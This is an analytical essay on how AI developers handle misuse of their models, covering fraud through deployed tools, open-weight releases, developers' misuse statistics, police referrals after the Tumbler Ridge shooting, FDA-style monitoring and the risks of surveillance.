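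A developer can also see the wrong part of an operation. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026) describes a Russian group that ran a sham research centre in Latin America. The group mainly used ChatGPT to write reports to an unknown superior, and in most cases OpenAI did not see it use the models to create campaign content. In the reports, the group claimed successes that OpenAI could hardly check from the conversations alone.

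### A misused product on a hosted model

Suppose a start-up uses a developer's hosted model to build a tool for writing marketing emails. Some of its customers use the tool to impersonate banks and cheat pensioners out of their savings. The fraudsters cause the harm, but under the Guiding Principles, what the developer should do depends on whether it contributed to the fraud or is only directly linked to it.

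BSR's *A Human Rights-Based Approach to Risk Mitigation* (2025) considers a similar case, in which bad actors get past a chatbot's "robust safety protections" to create disinformation. BSR, a consultancy whose members include Google, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft, considers the developer linked to the harm but not a contributor to it. A company comes closer to contributing if it knew or should have known about a harm and did nothing. The OECD adds that a contribution must be substantial, so a trivial lapse would not count.

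| Stage | Developer's likely connection to the fraud | What the developer should do |
|---|---|---|
| Before granting access | None yet | Ask what the product is for; forbid fraud in the contract; turn away a start-up that advertises emails no fraud filter can catch |
| First signs of fraud | Directly linked | Tell the start-up, help it find the accounts, and block similar requests |
| The start-up ignores the warning | Close to contributing | Set a deadline, limit the tool's access, and warn the banks |
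| The fraud continues and the developer keeps selling access | Contributing | End access and help repair the harm |

The developer has good reason to increase pressure on the start-up in stages, since cutting it off immediately would also hurt its honest customers. If the users were asking for help with a biological weapon instead, the developer should suspend access first and discuss it afterwards.

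The start-up has its own responsibility. If it let anyone send thousands of emails without checking their identity, it probably contributed to the fraud before the developer knew about it. Victims may not know which company to approach, so BSR's *A Human Rights Assessment of the Generative AI Value Chain* (2025) recommends a single point of contact to coordinate any remedy that requires several companies.

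The weak point in this analysis is the word "robust". Nearly every developer will say its safeguards were robust, and there is no agreed standard for judging this claim. If regulators accepted it without testing it, developers would count as merely linked to almost all misuse, and few victims could expect a remedy from them.

### The same misuse with an open-weight model

Now suppose the developer had published the model's trained parameters and the start-up ran its own copy on rented servers. The developer would receive no requests, so it could not see the fraud or cut off the start-up's access. Its licence might forbid fraud, but the developer could enforce it only after somebody reported the fraud. The start-up could still watch its own customers, and the company renting out the servers could still stop serving the start-up.

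If the fraudsters ran the model on their own computers, even these checks would disappear. The developer could publish a safer version, but it couldn't make them install it.

The four stages therefore reduce to one decision before release. The developer should ask how much a copy without safeguards would add to what fraudsters can already do. It could also offer the model only on its own servers for the first few months, to see how people try to misuse it while the developer can still decide against publishing the parameters.

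The Guiding Principles also fit this case less well. Under them, a company is directly linked to harm through a business relationship, and a developer could argue that it has no such relationship with a stranger who downloads its model for free. Its responsibility would then depend mainly on what it knew, or should have known, when it released the model.

The lack of monitoring also benefits many people. A hospital can use an open-weight model to analyse patients' records without sending them to another company. Searching private computers would be a bad way for a state to detect misuse. It can do more by watching for the harm itself, for example in fraud complaints, and by adding checks where a misuser needs goods or services from someone else. Someone who gets help designing a pathogen may still have to order DNA from a company that can screen the order.

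### What developers report

Several developers now publish figures on misuse. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) counts more than 40 networks that the company had disrupted and reported since February 2024, including scammers, hackers and covert influence campaigns. Later reports describe single cases in more detail. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026), for instance, covers a fake expert institute that claimed to be in Israel and appears to have reached only small audiences.

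Anthropic (2025) gives earlier figures to compare with the company's 2026 figures. OpenAI's 2026 figure below comes from its *Trust & transparency*, and its earlier figure comes from Ars Technica's *OpenAI's child exploitation reports increased sharply this year*.

| Measure | January–June 2025 | January–June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Accounts Anthropic banned | 690,000 | 11.4 million |
| Appeals to Anthropic | 35,000 | 398,000 |
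| Bans Anthropic reversed | 1,000 | 42,000 |
| Anthropic's child safety reports | 613 pieces of content | 15,079 reports |
| OpenAI's child safety reports | 75,027 | 126,597 |

Anthropic's bans rose more than sixteenfold in a year. It banned 1.45 million accounts in the second half of 2025, so most of the increase came in 2026. Misuse may not have risen as fast, because the count also depends on the number of users and the quality of detection. Anthropic's 2025 page mentions only breaches of its usage policy, while the 2026 page also lists breaches of its terms of service and of its rules on which countries it serves. The 11.4 million could therefore include accounts banned only because someone logged in from a country Anthropic doesn't serve.

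Anthropic reversed about 3% of the bans that users appealed in early 2025 and about 11% a year later. It may have made more mistakes or become more willing to admit them. Few banned users appeal, so the figures don't show how many of the bans that weren't appealed were wrong.

None of these figures measures how much harm the companies prevented. If a developer bans 100 scammers and 60 of them switch to another model, it can report 100 bans but has stopped at most 40. Such switching is a realistic worry, because OpenAI found in 2025 that more of the groups it disrupted appeared to use several companies' models. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) adds that such activity is seldom limited to one platform.

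The closest thing to a public programme for tracking harm across companies covers only child sexual abuse. American companies report it to the CyberTipline, run by the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, a non-profit that receives federal money. According to OpenAI, the centre reviews the reports and sends them to the police, and a company may report the same user or image more than once. The centre found that reports related to generative AI rose by 1,325% between 2023 and 2024. But Google and other large developers do not say what share of their reports involves AI, according to Ars Technica, which makes it hard to compare developers.

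Under this system, companies can match uploads against digital fingerprints of known illegal images. Such matches accounted for 12,614 of Anthropic's 15,079 reports in early 2026. This advantage would be hard to copy for fraud or plans to make a weapon. No such list of fingerprints exists for them, because an innocent person might ask many of the same questions.

### When a company should tell the police

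OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) sets out how the company handles threats of violence. Automated systems flag a conversation, and trained staff read it in context. They can dismiss the flag, ban the user or pass the case on for deeper investigation. OpenAI notifies the police when it finds an imminent and credible risk to other people.

In June 2025, this process led OpenAI to ban a user who later carried out a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, Canada. About a dozen employees had reviewed the conversations, which described gun violence, and some recommended contacting the Canadian police, according to The Next Web (2026). The company's leaders decided the case did not meet their threshold for doing so. O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, told the Canadian government that under its newer criteria the company would have referred the account to the police.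 She also said that the user had opened a second account, which OpenAI discovered only after the police named the attacker.

The case shows why banning a user is a poor substitute for referring them to the police. The ban ended the conversations OpenAI could see without reducing the danger the person posed, and the police did not learn of the warning. They might have combined it with information OpenAI did not have, such as earlier calls to the address or whether anyone there owned guns. The warning was harder to recognise in June 2025 than it is now, since OpenAI presumably had many other users who wrote about violence and never hurt anyone. That difficulty is a reason to let people with more information make the final judgement.

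OpenAI has since made its criteria more flexible and, at the ministers' request, promised direct contacts with the Canadian police. It made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September 2026. *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* (Rijo, 2026) points out that the company did not say which countries received them, how many led to charges or how the total compares with earlier quarters. OpenAI plans to publish a safety report every six months from early 2027, but it has not promised to include this information, which people outside the company need to judge whether 200 referrals is too many or too few.

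### How regulators watch medicines

Drug regulators face a similar problem, because a trial on a few thousand people can miss a rare side effect. An American drug maker must report a serious and unexpected side effect to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) within 15 days of learning about it. Doctors and patients can report side effects too, but when Lorna Hazell and Saad Shakir reviewed 37 studies of such reporting in 2006, they found a median under-reporting rate of 94%.

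Individual reports are especially bad at revealing a harm that is common anyway. Merck sold the painkiller rofecoxib (Vioxx) from 1999 to 2004. A doctor whose elderly patient had a heart attack had little reason to suspect a painkiller. Merck withdrew the drug after a clinical trial showed that it increased the risk of heart attacks and strokes. David Graham, an FDA scientist, and colleagues also found evidence of the danger in records of about 1.4 million patients in California, by comparing people who took the drug with people who took a competitor's.

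In 2007 Congress told the FDA to develop a way to search health data itself, which led to a system called Sentinel. The FDA sends a question as a computer program to insurers and hospitals, which run it on the patient records they hold and generally send back totals rather than names. The FDA therefore doesn't have to wait for a manufacturer to notice or admit a problem.

A public body could question AI developers in the same way. Suppose five developers each see four accounts asking about an unusual step in making a toxin, and each investigates only when it sees ten. None would investigate, but a body that asked all five would learn of 20 accounts. Some might belong to the same person, which would also be worth knowing.

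The comparison is limited because a health record shows which drug a patient took, while a crime report rarely shows whether the criminal used AI, let alone which model. A state therefore can't compare harm among users and non-users as the FDA can. It could start by having the police record any AI use they find on a suspect's devices, and by asking victims of fraud to submit the messages they received. These records would be incomplete, partly because criminals, unlike most patients, have a reason to hide what they used. But they would cover the use of open-weight models, which developers can't record.

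### Whether monitoring becomes state surveillance

People tell chatbots things they would not tell the police. In many countries the police need a court's permission to read private messages, but a company can often search conversations on its own service under terms the user accepted. A government that relies on companies to search these conversations could therefore get information that a judge would not have let it collect.

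An Epoch Times article on Bill C-34, a digital safety bill the Canadian government proposed in 2026, makes this objection. It warns that unclear duties and large penalties would strongly encourage chatbot companies to protect themselves in ways that harm their users. The worry is serious because a company that could be fined for missing a threat, but not for reporting an innocent person, would naturally report too many people.

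Such searches could flag many innocent people. Suppose 100 of a service's 100 million users are planning an attack. A detector that catches 90 of them and wrongly flags only 0.1% of everyone else would flag about 100,000 innocent people, so fewer than one flag in 1,000 would be correct. If the company sent every flag to the police, it would expose those people to suspicion and make the real threats hard to find.

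Even a careful referral can seriously harm someone who has not been convicted. Rijo describes a Brazilian case in which OpenAI told the FBI about a farmer who had allegedly discussed killing his son, and the FBI passed the information to Brazil. The man spent 54 days in custody. His lawyer denies his guilt and says OpenAI handed over his messages without ChatGPT's replies. A court needs both sides of a conversation to judge whether someone was making a plan, telling a story or following the chatbot's lead.

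American law offers a useful compromise by requiring companies to report the child abuse images they know about without requiring them to search for any. If the law did require searches, a court might treat the company as the government's agent, and the constitutional limits on police searches would then apply. A similar rule for threats of violence would require a company to report an imminent danger it had found, without making it read every conversation to look for one.

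Requests from governments need limits too. OpenAI received 75 requests for the content of users' conversations or files in the second half of 2025 and 146 in the first half of 2026. It disclosed data in response to 62 of the 75 but to only one of ten emergency requests, so it does not hand over everything officials ask for. The public knows much less about national security orders. Anthropic reports only that it received between 0 and 99 of them in 2024, and it publishes that range a year late.

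Canada's bill would improve on company policy in one respect, by letting a public commission issue guidance on when services should contact the police (GALA, *New digital safety regime raises the bar for social media platforms*). Chatbot companies would also have to be open about their thresholds for reporting a crisis (To Do Canada, *What Bill C-34 could mean for children under 16 on social media*). Prime Minister Mark Carney said in September that Parliament would address AI safety in the autumn, but it was unclear whether he meant this bill or a new one (Karadeglija, 2026, *Parliament to address AI safety, Carney says after Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT reports*).

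The surveillance objection is strong against a general duty to search private conversations and against heavy fines for every missed threat. It is much weaker against a narrow duty to report an imminent danger that a company already knows about, if the law sets the threshold and the police need a court order to get more. It hardly applies to a system like Sentinel, as long as the totals are large enough not to identify anyone.

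### Whether contracts push responsibility onto deployers

A developer could avoid much of this work by writing a contract that makes the deployer responsible for every use of the model. The deployer is often a small company that can't negotiate the terms or examine how the model works. According to BSR's assessment of the AI industry, the companies closest to users may be best placed to spot harm but may lack the skills and money to deal with it.

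Developers can fairly reply that a general-purpose model goes into thousands of products, and that a safeguard that suits one may ruin another. For example, a chatbot for children should refuse to discuss suicide methods, but a tool for forensic doctors may have to discuss them. BSR accepts that developers may not be able to deal with every risk in the model itself.

It makes more sense to give each task to the company that can do it. The start-up with the email tool can check who its customers are, limit how many messages they send and answer complaints. It can't retrain the model or know that fraudsters have found a new way around the safeguards in another company's product, so the developer has to do the retraining and pass on the warning. A contract can settle which company pays the other after a harm, but it doesn't remove the developer's responsibility under the Guiding Principles.

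The law can require developers to share some of what they know. The EU's AI Act generally requires developers of general-purpose models to give documentation of the models' capabilities and limits to companies that build on them. Developers can also provide tools, which small deployers may need more than documents. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Strengthening the fight against online child sexual abuse* announced a tool for detecting abuse images, along with practical guidance for other developers. Deployers also need notice before a developer changes a model, because their safety tests apply only to the version they tested.
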